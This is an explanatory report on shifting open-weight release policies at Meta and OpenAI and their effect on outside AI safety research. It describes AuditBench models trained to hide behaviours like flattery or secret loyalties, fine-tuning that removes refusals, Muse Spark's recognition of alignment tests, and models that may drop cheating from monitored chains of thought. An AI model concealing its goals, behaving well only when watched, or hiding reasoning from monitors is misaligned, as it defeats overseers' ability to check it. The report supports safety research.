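# Changing open-weight release policies at American AI developers and their effect on outside safety research

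## What is an open-weight release, and why do safety researchers need one?

In an open-weight release, a developer publishes an AI model's weights for anyone to download. The weights are numbers set during training, and they encode what the model has learned, according to a July 2024 report by NTIA, the US telecommunications agency. A language model uses its weights in nearly every step of the calculations that turn a prompt into a reply, so they largely determine how it behaves. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, examine its internal calculations as it runs, and train it further.

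Many developers keep their models' weights private. Outsiders can use these closed models only through a chat page or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send prompts. An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, whatever the licence says and whether or not the developer also publishes the training data. A fully open model comes with its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. Companies and newspapers often call any downloadable model "open source", but the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition* also requires the code and information about the training data. Meta's Llama models fall short of that standard, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, because their licence restricts use and Meta published the code for running them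 but not for training them.

Outside researchers, who do not work for the developer and have no privileged access to its systems, often cannot examine a model's internals unless its weights are released. Meta, OpenAI and Google have all supplied models for this purpose, and all three have changed what they release, when, at what size and on what terms. Meta changed most sharply. It withheld the weights of its best models in April 2026, then published the weights of a large model again in October.

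### Openness as a matter of degree

The idea of openness as a scale comes largely from Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing models. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, and perhaps no word that the model exists | Google's Imagen |
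| Gradual or staged | Access that widens over a set period | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A simple interface on the developer's servers | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Queries from software, sometimes with further training | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other part | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | BigScience's BLOOM |

Even the ends of the scale are open to dispute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts BLOOM one step below fully open because its licence limits what people may do with it. Staged release also fits the scale poorly, since it describes a timetable rather than a kind of access. For example, OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, and anyone can download it today. Solaiman also found that language models with fewer than six billion parameters (the numbers inside a model, including its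 weights) tended towards the open end, while large companies tended to close their more powerful models.

### What a service withholds

A researcher who can only send prompts and read replies has what auditors call black-box access. According to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), such a researcher can run a set of test questions and search for harmful replies by hand or by automated trial and error. But the researcher cannot see the model's activations, which are the intermediate values it computes on the way to a reply. The gradients are also hidden. These measure how the output would shift if any number in the computation changed slightly, and they make the search for weaknesses far more efficient. When the service refuses a request, the researcher cannot tell whether the refusal comes from the model's own training or from a separate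 filter that the developer could switch off at any time.

Open weights also help people study closed models. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing them on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones.

A service could in principle offer much more. Some already let customers fine-tune a model, or train it a little further on their own examples. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets an outsider run any analysis remotely but not copy the weights. That was mostly a proposal in 2024, when *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* found that APIs lacked the depth and flexibility that much research requires.

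### The research that needs weights

A researcher who suspects that a model flatters its users' politics can use prompts to compare its replies to conservative and liberal users, but she can't know what her prompts missed. With the weights, she can also record the model's activations and train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. Casper and colleagues argue that if no probe can do this, that is stronger evidence that the model will not pander in this way. A successful probe is weaker evidence that the model does pander, because the information can be present inside the model without the model using it.

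Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find out what a network represents without the researcher having to name it first, as a probe requires. This is difficult because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, perhaps because the network packs more concepts into a layer than the layer has dimensions. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes the usual remedy. The activations at one point in the model form a list of *d* numbers, *x*. A small second network computes a much longer list, *c* = ReLU(*Mx* + *b*), where *M* and *b* are learned in training and ReLU turns every negative result into zero. A decoder then reconstructs *x* from *c*. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many entries at once, so that only a few entries of *c* are active for any given word. With luck, each entry then corresponds to something a person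 can recognise.

The numbers in *M* apply to one place in one model. The same position in the list means something else in another model, so sparse autoencoders and probes are specific to one model. Google's *Gemma Scope* documentation offers separate sets of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, both from Google's family of open-weight models. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Gemma Scope* that the high cost of training such sets had limited research outside industry. They published sparse autoencoders for every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models and for selected layers of the largest.

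Weights also let researchers change a model's internals and observe the effect. In an example from Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the model normally says it has no feelings or preferences when asked about itself, but professes a love of plunder when a set of "pirate" features is switched on. Researchers can also delete a component, and if a behaviour disappears with it, the component was probably part of the cause. Reading activations can only establish a correlation, so these interventions are important in interpretability work.

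Some researchers deliberately train a model to show a flaw, so that they can test whether a method for finding flaws works. Such a model is called a model organism. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They instilled each behaviour with either 6,000 chat transcripts, half of which displayed it, or 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then used one of two methods to train each version not to disclose its behaviour when questioned. These combinations produced 56 models, all of which they published. Most of the group worked at Anthropic or in its fellows programme, so they were outsiders in relation to Meta's model.

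The transcripts came from a version of Anthropic's Claude, so this is a case of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers mostly use distillation to give a small model some of a large model's ability. The small model learns to imitate the large model's replies but has its own weights, so a probe made for the large model won't work on it, and whatever a researcher finds inside it may not be true of the original.

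AuditBench also provides the best evidence against overstating the importance of weights. Sheshadri and colleagues had an automated investigator look for the models' hidden behaviours. With ordinary chat, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best result, 58.0%, came from a tool that only prompts the model, giving it many plain-text openings to continue. Sparse autoencoders helped little, and one method of altering the activations, meant to make the model more honest, cut success to 22.3%. Prompting may therefore be better than examining a model's internals for finding flaws, at least when the investigator is an AI agent that often makes poor use of what its tools find. But the group still needed the weights to publish 56 altered copies of Llama for others to test. The most successful tool also works by removing the chat format, which a service that accepts only chat messages does not permit.

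The case for access to weights is strongest for testing whether safeguards survive retraining. After a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, a researcher can fine-tune it on harmful examples and measure how much of the refusal is left. Often little remains, and Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a small number of examples undid almost all of it. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data may work better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which this resisted hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report successes in reducing models' knowledge of biological risks, but also a study that found one version of such filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family.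 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must include malicious fine-tuning, OpenAI's name for training a model towards dangerous capabilities before release to estimate the worst that others could do with it.

Finally, researchers need open weights to check old results. A model behind an API can change without notice, as *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out, while a local copy stays the same. Developers also withdraw old models from service, and *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) lists access to earlier versions as a requirement for outside scrutiny. AuditBench shows the value of a fixed copy. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 of AuditBench's model organisms against criteria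 fixed in advance. Each had to show its stated behaviour in more than half of its replies to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unaltered Qwen 3 14B. Seven passed. The other six may still have their stated behaviours, since the bar was high and the prompts were new, but researchers who had planned to use them as known cases now have reason to recheck them.

### Why a release cannot be recalled

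In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI cannot do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper, O'Brien and colleagues compared the two cases. A developer can remove its weights from Hugging Face, which deters casual users, but it cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded or stop them from sharing those copies. The French company Mistral released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that, as NTIA observes, no single party controls.

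Whatever Meta decides about its next model, existing copies of Llama 3.3 70B will still run, and so will the AuditBench models built on it. This is a serious problem for controlling misuse, but it protects research that relies on those models. A change of policy could still prevent researchers from getting the next model's weights and testing whether earlier results hold for it.

### Five things a developer can change

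The most obvious difference between releases is whether the developer publishes the weights at all. When Meta introduced Muse Spark in April 2026, it limited API access to a private preview for selected partners, which Fortune (2026) judged more restrictive than its rivals' paid models.

A developer can also publish the weights after a delay. This delay is different from the lag, which is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and any open-weight model reaching it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the lag at less than a year, and the Singapore Consensus puts it at only several months. A researcher waiting for one company's model may wait longer than that, or indefinitely.

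Developers also choose which sizes of model to release. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of models meant to run on a laptop, but only announced a plan to open the larger Muse Spark 1.2 (Fortune, 2026). Small models are convenient but may lack the abilities that worry safety researchers. Large models can require hardware that researchers can't afford, even when the models themselves are free. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight high-end Nvidia chips, costing $200,000 or more, to run in compressed form, and that retraining it in full takes 3.25 terabytes of memory.

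Many recent models use only some of their parameters at a time, so the parameter count in an announcement can be a misleading guide to the hardware they need. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each piece of text through just a few. Its total parameters determine how much memory it needs, while its active parameters determine how much calculation each word requires. A model with 100 billion total parameters and 5 billion active ones calculates about as fast as a 5-billion-parameter model, but at two bytes per parameter it needs about 200 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has.

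The licence can differ between models, or between sizes within a model family. Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, released the smaller Qwen2 models under permissive terms and the larger ones under more restrictive terms. For safety work, the redistribution clause is often the important one, because publishing a model organism means distributing a modified copy of somebody else's model.

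A release can include more than the model's weights. Solaiman separated access to the model itself from the parts that help others judge its risks, such as evaluation results and details of the training data, and from the parts that help others rebuild it, such as training code and settings. A developer can also release the base model, which is the model before it is trained to behave as an assistant. Without it, a researcher can't easily tell which traits came from that later training. Lieberum and colleagues trained most of their sparse autoencoders on the base versions of Gemma 2, and they could offer those autoencoders to outsiders only because Google had published the base versions too.

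## How did Meta move from open to closed models and partly back?

From February 2023 to April 2025, Meta published the weights of almost every main language model it announced, all under the name Llama. In April 2026 it introduced a second family, Muse, and kept the first model closed. It has since released the weights of two Muse models but offers its strongest ones only as a service.

| Date | Model | Largest weights published | Licence |
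|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Llama | 65 billion parameters | Non-commercial research |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | 70 billion | Custom, commercial use allowed |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | Custom |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | 400 billion | Custom, with an EU exclusion |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | None | Closed |
| 9 July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | None | Closed |
| 5 August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | None until October | Closed |
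| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder and Wonder Full | None | Closed |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | Muse Model License |
| 9 November 2026 | Muse Ember | None | Closed |

### Llama's licences and the letter of 2024

Meta released the first Llama under a non-commercial research licence to people who applied for it. Within about a week, somebody had posted the weights as a torrent. Llama 2 came with a custom licence that allowed commercial use, but companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission. Few companies besides Meta's largest rivals had close to that many users. A clause that mattered more to researchers barred them from using Llama 2's outputs to improve any other language model, which ruled out a good deal of distillation.

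Meta dropped that ban with Llama 3.1 but kept a naming rule introduced three months earlier with Llama 3. Under the Llama 3.2 licence, anyone who distributes an AI model built with Llama must put "Llama" at the start of its name, keep a copyright notice with every copy and follow Meta's acceptable use policy. These duties did not stop safety researchers from publishing altered models. The 56 AuditBench models, for example, are altered copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released under similar terms.

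When Meta released Llama 3.1, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Intelligibberish, a blog critical of Meta's later change of course, quotes his claim that open-source AI "represents the world's best shot" at turning the technology into opportunity and security for everyone. Zuckerberg also argued that open models would be safer than closed ones because more people could examine them. He thought large institutions running the same models could keep small-scale misusers in check.

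Three months before the letter, Zuckerberg had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would not open a model if its abilities had changed qualitatively and releasing it seemed irresponsible. The letter was therefore not necessarily a promise to open every model.

### Llama 4 and the model that never came

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025. It also previewed a third, Behemoth, which it called its most powerful yet and described as a teacher for the other two, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Adds 'Multimodal' Models to Its Llama AI Stable*. Meta put Behemoth's size at nearly two trillion parameters, about five times Maverick's. A full year before Meta openly kept any model closed, outsiders could study the two models that had learned from Behemoth but not Behemoth itself, because Meta never published its weights.

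The Llama 4 licence also excluded a large group of researchers. ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences, reproduces a clause that withholds rights to Llama 4's multimodal models from anyone domiciled in the European Union and any company based mainly there. Meta had advertised Scout and Maverick as natively multimodal, meaning they were designed from the start to handle images as well as text, so the clause covered the entire release. A researcher living in Paris could use other people's products built on Llama 4 but had no licence to download and examine the model itself.

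The models disappointed many people who had a licence to use them. The Decoder reports that Maverick scored 18 and Scout 13 at launch on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines the results of several benchmarks. Zuckerberg then reorganised Meta's AI work around a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Alexandr Wang.

In July 2025 Zuckerberg published another letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, mostly about AI that would help individuals pursue their own goals. In a passage on release policy, he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He named no model or threshold, so a researcher planning a project on Llama could learn little from the letter except that future weights were no longer assured.

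After Llama 4, Meta did not release another open-weight model in its main line for sixteen months, until Muse Glimmer. The longest previous gap between numbered Llama generations was the twelve months between Llama 3 and Llama 4, during which Meta released Llama 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3.

Meta kept publishing research models in the meantime. Baseten, a company that hosts models, lists two for computer vision in Meta's current portfolio: DINOv3, released in August 2025, and Segment Anything 3, released that November. For language research, the more useful release was Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter language model for work on code, which Meta's research group FAIR published in September 2025. FAIR included checkpoints from several stages of training, which Meta had not done for Llama. The licence allows only non-commercial research. *Life After Llama*'s description of Muse Spark as Meta's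 first AI model in a year is therefore true only of the flagship line. Still, a specialised coding model is a poor substitute for researchers who want to study the assistant Meta offers the public.

### The closed Muse Spark

Meta introduced Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. People could use it through Meta's assistant after logging in with a Facebook or Instagram account, and selected partners got a private preview of the API. Meta extended API access to other external developers with Muse Spark 1.1, according to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*. The announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*, is dated 9 July. So for three months, most outside researchers had no approved way even to run large automated tests on Meta's best model.

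Meta presented the closure as temporary from the first day. Zuckerberg wrote on Threads, Meta's social network, that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Meta was more cautious in its blog post, where it said it hoped to open-source future versions, Fortune reported.

Meta's safety testing suggests one reason for withholding the weights. Before adding safeguards, Meta judged that Muse Spark had probably reached the "high risk" category for chemical and biological capabilities, according to its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*. It then added several layers of protection, found that the model very reliably refused hazardous chemistry and biology requests, and on that basis released it inside Meta AI. Some of those layers, such as filters on the service, work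 outside the model, and anyone who downloaded the weights could leave them off. They could also try to train away the refusals, so Meta's case for releasing Muse Spark as a service would not have justified publishing the weights.

PulseAugur's *Meta keeps Muse Spark AI closed due to safety concerns* attributes the decision to the risk of chemical and biological misuse. That page is a machine-written summary of a single source, so it is weak evidence by itself, though it agrees with Meta's report. Wang gave a broader reason in October. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, he told Bloomberg that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for reasons of security and performance. A company could cite "performance" for almost any decision to withhold a model, and Wang's general rule would apply even to a top model that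 posed no biological risk. The discussion of why companies change their policies covers how much commercial motives contributed to the decision.

The closure came when outside researchers had good reason to want the weights. Meta reported that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had tested a near-launch version of Muse Spark and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen in any model. The model often recognised a scenario as an alignment test and reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being evaluated. Its good behaviour in tests is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. With the weights, researchers could look for the internal activity associated with recognising a test, suppress it, and see whether the model still behaves well. In April, only Meta and anyone it had given access could try this.

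### Glimmer and Muse Spark Open

The wait for open weights ended on 10 August, when Meta released Muse Glimmer. Hugging Face (2026) describes it as a multimodal model of 30 billion parameters, distilled from Muse and intended for people who want to run an AI agent on their own hardware. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up about 60 gigabytes and fit on a single high-end chip, which makes the model a manageable size for interpretability work.

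Meta chose the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard licence that allows commercial use, modification and redistribution. It does not require derivatives to carry Meta's brand. The Hugging Face user arpecious has already published a model, *Optime 30B*, without "Muse" in its name but with Glimmer's model card (the document that describes a model's purpose and testing) still attached. Under the Llama 3.2 rule, the name of a model built that way would have had to start with "Llama".

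Glimmer is a distilled model, so a researcher who finds a "this is a test" feature in it has reason to suspect that Muse Spark has one too, but cannot confirm it.

On the day of Glimmer's release, Wang also said that Muse Spark 1.2 would get an open-weight version, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*. Meta had launched 1.2 as a closed model five days earlier. It published the weights as Muse Spark Open on 15 October, 71 days after the closed launch.

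Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for any one word. The model can take in a million tokens, or word fragments, at once. People can download it from Hugging Face and the catalogues of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Meta justified the release with its belief that "the future is for everyone", which it took to include the freedom to run advanced models at home.

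The name caused some confusion about which model this was. By October Meta already had a newer closed version, Muse Spark 1.3, and some observers suspected that Muse Spark Open was a copy of 1.3 that safety training had damaged. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thought it was much more likely to be 1.2 with extra safety training that had lowered its score on the Artificial Analysis index by about one point. *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), by the Meta engineers who work on PyTorch, the software most researchers use to build and run neural networks, confirms that the model builds on the August release, with additional safety training.

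According to the same post, Muse Spark Open and the closed Muse Spark 1.3 share a base model, which may prove valuable to outside researchers. The two models started with the same weights and diverged only in later training, so features found in one have a fair chance of appearing in the other, and a much better one than with a distilled model. Researchers can't check this directly in 1.3, but they can find a feature in the open model, use it to predict how the closed one will behave, and test the prediction through the API.

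The extra safety training also makes the open model different from the one people used in August, so tests of how often Muse Spark Open refuses dangerous requests do not measure how often the Muse Spark 1.2 service refused them. Mixpeek, a company that sells tools for searching video and documents, states in its guide to the Muse models that the weights behind the API remain closed and that Muse Spark Open is a separate version.

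### What Meta's safety framework required

In February 2025, before it released Llama 4, Meta committed in its *Frontier AI Framework* to rating models by how much they would help someone carry out a catastrophic attack. If a model would give significant help, Meta would rate it high risk and not release it until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. If a model would uniquely enable such an attack, Meta would stop development.

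The April 2026 report on Muse Spark follows the same pattern, with a high rating before safeguards and a release after they were added. It cites an "Advanced AI Scaling Framework", while the October announcement cites a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". Meta may have renamed one set of rules, but it is unclear whether the two models passed the same test.

Meta states that Muse Spark Open met the thresholds that the framework requires for release and that the results show strong safeguards across the risk categories measured. It refers readers to the model card for details. The announcement contains no rating of the model before safeguards, so it does not show whether the open model is less dangerous than the original Muse Spark without them or only better trained to refuse.

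The difference matters because fine-tuning easily removes refusals, as Casper and colleagues recount. According to PyTorch, the extra training was meant to make the model more robust against misuse when it runs without the guardrails of a surrounding service. That is the right aim for an open release, but it covers people who misuse the model as released and may not cover those who retrain it first. The announcement contains no result for malicious fine-tuning. In the model card, which Lambert quotes, Meta also recommends deploying the model with additional guardrails. A careful company will follow that recommendation, but someone who wants help with a weapon won't.

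Meta described its full evaluation report as "available soon" on the day it released the weights, so people could download the model before they could read the complete case for its safety. Because no developer can recall published weights, anything troubling in the report would have come too late to change the decision. However, outsiders with enough hardware could check the result by running the fine-tuning test themselves, since they had the weights and Meta had added support for the model to TorchTitan, its software for large-scale training.

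### The Muse Model License

Glimmer has a standard licence that needs little interpretation, but Muse Spark Open has a custom one. According to Lambert, it contains most of the restrictions he has criticised in open-weight licences over the years. A company that uses the model in a product must display the words "Built with Muse", every user must accept an acceptable use policy, and companies above a revenue threshold need a separate agreement with Meta. Lambert reads these terms as also applying to the model's outputs and any derivatives, which leaves it unclear whether people can safely use its text to train other models.

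Accounts of the revenue threshold conflict. Lambert puts it at $20 million a month, or $240 million a year, across the whole of a company that deploys the model. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* puts it at $20 million over the previous 12 months and applies it to businesses that offer the model or its derivative outputs through an API or a similar service. A start-up with yearly revenue of $50 million that offers the model through an API would be exempt on the first account but not on the second.

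Most academic researchers can ignore the threshold. Financial Express reports that they may use the model without financial limits, and Lambert finds that the licence permits internal research. Publishing altered copies of Muse Spark Open is less straightforward for a group like the one behind AuditBench, which worked mostly at Anthropic, a company far above either figure. Such a group would first have to establish whether publication counted as deploying the model or offering it as a service. This was hardly an issue under the Llama 2 rule, since Anthropic had far fewer than 700 million monthly users in 2023.

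Acceptable use policies are also awkward for safety researchers because part of their work is training models to do what the policies forbid, to learn how easily it can be done. Llama's licences had such restrictions too, and researchers still did a large body of safety work on Llama. Lambert expects Meta to pursue only egregious violations of the new licence. That forecast is reasonable, but a university's legal office may want a firmer assurance.

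There is already some evidence that people can pass on modified copies. Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software, has published *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, a version converted for local use, and labels it with Meta's licence. Meta's own copy on Hugging Face is gated, according to Mixpeek, so users must log in and accept conditions before downloading it. Neither Lambert nor Financial Express mentions an exclusion for the EU, so European researchers may be better off than they were with Llama 4.

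### What stayed closed

Meta launched two stronger closed models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, three days before it released Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes them as the company's most capable models. Muse Wonder is available through Meta's API and its coding product, Muse Code, while Muse Wonder Full is available only to Muse Code subscribers. Lambert places them behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks and level with the best models from OpenAI and Google.

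Meta also says that both models build on larger and stronger base models than the Spark line. Researchers who study Muse Spark Open therefore have less reason to infer that their findings hold for Wonder than for Muse Spark 1.3, because Wonder does not share a base model with Muse Spark Open.

Meta's newest model, Muse Ember, is also closed. Meta announced the small, cheap model for repetitive tasks on 9 November and charges $0.10 per million input tokens, according to Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026). Google now offers Ember, Wonder and Muse Spark 1.3 in its Model Garden through managed APIs, according to Business Today's *Sundar Pichai welcomes Mark Zuckerberg's Meta AI models to Google Cloud*. The same catalogue offers Muse Spark Open for download, so a model's listing there doesn't show whether its weights are open.

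Meta has opened Ember, a model of 816 billion parameters, and withheld the one that Mint calls the smallest in the family, so it is not simply opening small models and selling large ones, as Glimmer might have suggested. Mint also reports that Meta trained Ember with Wonder Full, so perhaps Meta now withholds whatever descends from its current best model and opens models from the previous generation. Wang's remark about the most advanced technology also suggests this. But the pattern is based on two releases over a few months, and Meta could break it with its next announcement.

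Zuckerberg's own statements don't settle the matter. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* notes that he has argued that a small number of companies should not control advanced AI. TechCentral.ie reports that he also suggested on a podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret, but Meta does not publish the weights of its own most powerful models. Meta's narrower statements in 2026 were a better guide to what it did next than the 2024 letter. In April it said it hoped to open later versions, and it did. In August Wang named a particular model, which Meta released 66 days later.

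### Is "retreat" the right word?

It fits best if the question is whether Meta publishes weights at all. In the Llama years Meta published weights for its models, with Behemoth as the exception. Since April 2026 it has announced at least eight Muse language models, counting Wonder and Wonder Full separately, and outsiders can download Glimmer and a modified version of Muse Spark 1.2. The original Muse Spark, which Apollo found highly alert to being tested, remains closed.

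Meta has also become slower to release weights. It usually published Llama weights on the day it announced a model, but people could use Muse Spark 1.2 for 71 days before its weights were available. That delay is short for academic research, where a single project can take a year. The gap between Meta's open-weight releases of large general-purpose models was longer, at 18 months from Llama 4 to Muse Spark Open.

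Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B, and is the largest language model whose weights Meta has published. Few researchers will be able to make full use of it, however. Meta advertises that it runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, but at two bytes per parameter the weights alone would need about 1,630 gigabytes, so the claim depends on storing them in roughly half that space or less. Retraining every parameter takes several times more memory still. Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, is easy to handle, but Meta has released no model between these two sizes to replace Llama 3.3 70B. AuditBench used that model, which was large enough to show interesting behaviour and small enough for a modest research group to retrain.

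Meta has loosened some licence terms and tightened others. Glimmer's licence is less restrictive than any Llama model's. Muse Spark Open's licence is stricter than Llama's for mid-sized companies and perhaps more generous to Europeans, but it changes little for a university group that wants to study the model privately.

Meta provided working fine-tuning code for Muse Spark Open on the first day. With Llama 4, it had also published the base versions of Scout and Maverick, but the October announcement mentions only the finished model, which includes the additional safety training. To find out what that training changed, a researcher would need the version without it, which Meta did not release.

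## Why did OpenAI return to open weights in 2025, and has it continued?

OpenAI closed its language models long before Meta did. After publishing the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, it released no other language model's weights until August 2025, when it published two models called gpt-oss. As of 4 December 2026, it had not released a general-purpose successor. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as it could and measured the result. The same test would be much harder for its newer models to pass.

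### GPT-2 and the closed years

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published the weights of only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It held back the largest, with 1.5 billion, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The staged release gave outside groups time to study the smaller versions and work on detecting machine-written text. Some researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger.

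OpenAI offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, only through an API in 2020, and kept its later language models closed too. It still published other kinds of model in those years. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) mentions CLIP, which matches images with text, and Whisper, which transcribes speech.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had considered returning to open weights earlier. On 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, he told the board by email that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware. He wanted to do this before Stability AI or anyone else did, and thought it would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email came to light in the lawsuit Musk v. Altman, and the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) reprinted the passage. OpenAI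 never released that model. Doing so would have given outside researchers access to the weights, although Altman's stated aim was to hold back rivals.

### The delays of 2025

In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had succeeded with open models, Altman admitted that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about them, according to Fortune (2025). On 31 March he announced that OpenAI planned to release an open-weight reasoning model, one that works through a problem in writing before it answers. He gave no date beyond "the coming months", according to Reuters' *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months* (2025).

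Altman postponed the release twice. In June he moved it to later in the summer, saying the research team had done something unexpected and impressive. Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* shows how little this explanation revealed about the model. In July he said, more concretely, that OpenAI needed to run additional safety tests, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*.

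OpenAI had particular reason to be cautious about biology. That same month it launched ChatGPT Agent, a closed product that can browse the web and carry out tasks, and treated it as having "High" biological capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), who all worked at OpenAI, give this as a reason testing the biological capabilities of gpt-oss was especially important. They don't say whether the rating contributed to the delay.

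### What researchers received

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. It chose the Apache 2.0 licence, as Meta later did for Muse Glimmer.

| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 117 billion | 21 billion |
| Active parameters per token | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Layers | 36 | 24 |
| Experts (active per token) | 128 (4) | 32 (4) |
| Memory needed to run it | 80 gigabytes | 16 gigabytes |
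| Closed OpenAI model with similar scores | o4-mini | o3-mini |

The comparisons in the last row are OpenAI's own. If they are right, outsiders could now examine a model about as capable as one that OpenAI was still selling as a service. Both models handle only text, and OpenAI trained them mostly on English, with an emphasis on science, mathematics and code.

The larger model fits on a single high-end chip because OpenAI stores most of its weights in MXFP4, a compressed format that uses about four bits per weight. At two bytes per parameter, the model would need roughly 234 gigabytes. Researchers who want to retrain it usually have to convert the weights to a less compressed format, so fine-tuning usually needs more than 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model can run on a good laptop.

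For safety researchers, the most unusual part of the release was the chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. This reasoning may show that a model is going to cheat on a task. But if a developer directly penalises such reasoning, the model may learn to leave it out and cheat anyway. OpenAI therefore did not directly supervise the chain of thought of either model, and hoped that researchers would use the models to build their own monitoring systems. Training still shaped the reasoning indirectly, because OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

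OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b often violates instructions in its chain of thought while following them in its answer. In one demonstration, OpenAI told the model never to use the number 5 in any form, then asked what "chive" becomes if "f" replaces "ch". The model repeatedly wrote "five" in its chain of thought, where it also wrote reminders that the word was forbidden, but its answer described the word as the one for a number just under six. OpenAI warns developers not to show the chain of thought to users because it may contain harmful or invented material. Researchers with the weights can also compare what the model writes about its reasoning with the activations behind it.

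OpenAI released neither base models nor training data. Without the data, outsiders cannot check which dangerous material OpenAI removed. Experts told Fortune that the models were hardly "open", because OpenAI still kept secret the data and methods behind its most advanced systems.

The link between gpt-oss and OpenAI's closed models is also fairly loose. OpenAI says it trained gpt-oss to be an assistant by a process similar to o4-mini's, but it doesn't say that any closed model shares a base with gpt-oss. Findings about gpt-oss may therefore apply less well to ChatGPT than findings about Muse Spark Open do to Muse Spark 1.3.

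### How dangerous could an attacker make it?

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues point out that this measures the model as released, whereas a determined attacker will retrain it first. So they did this retraining themselves and called it malicious fine-tuning.

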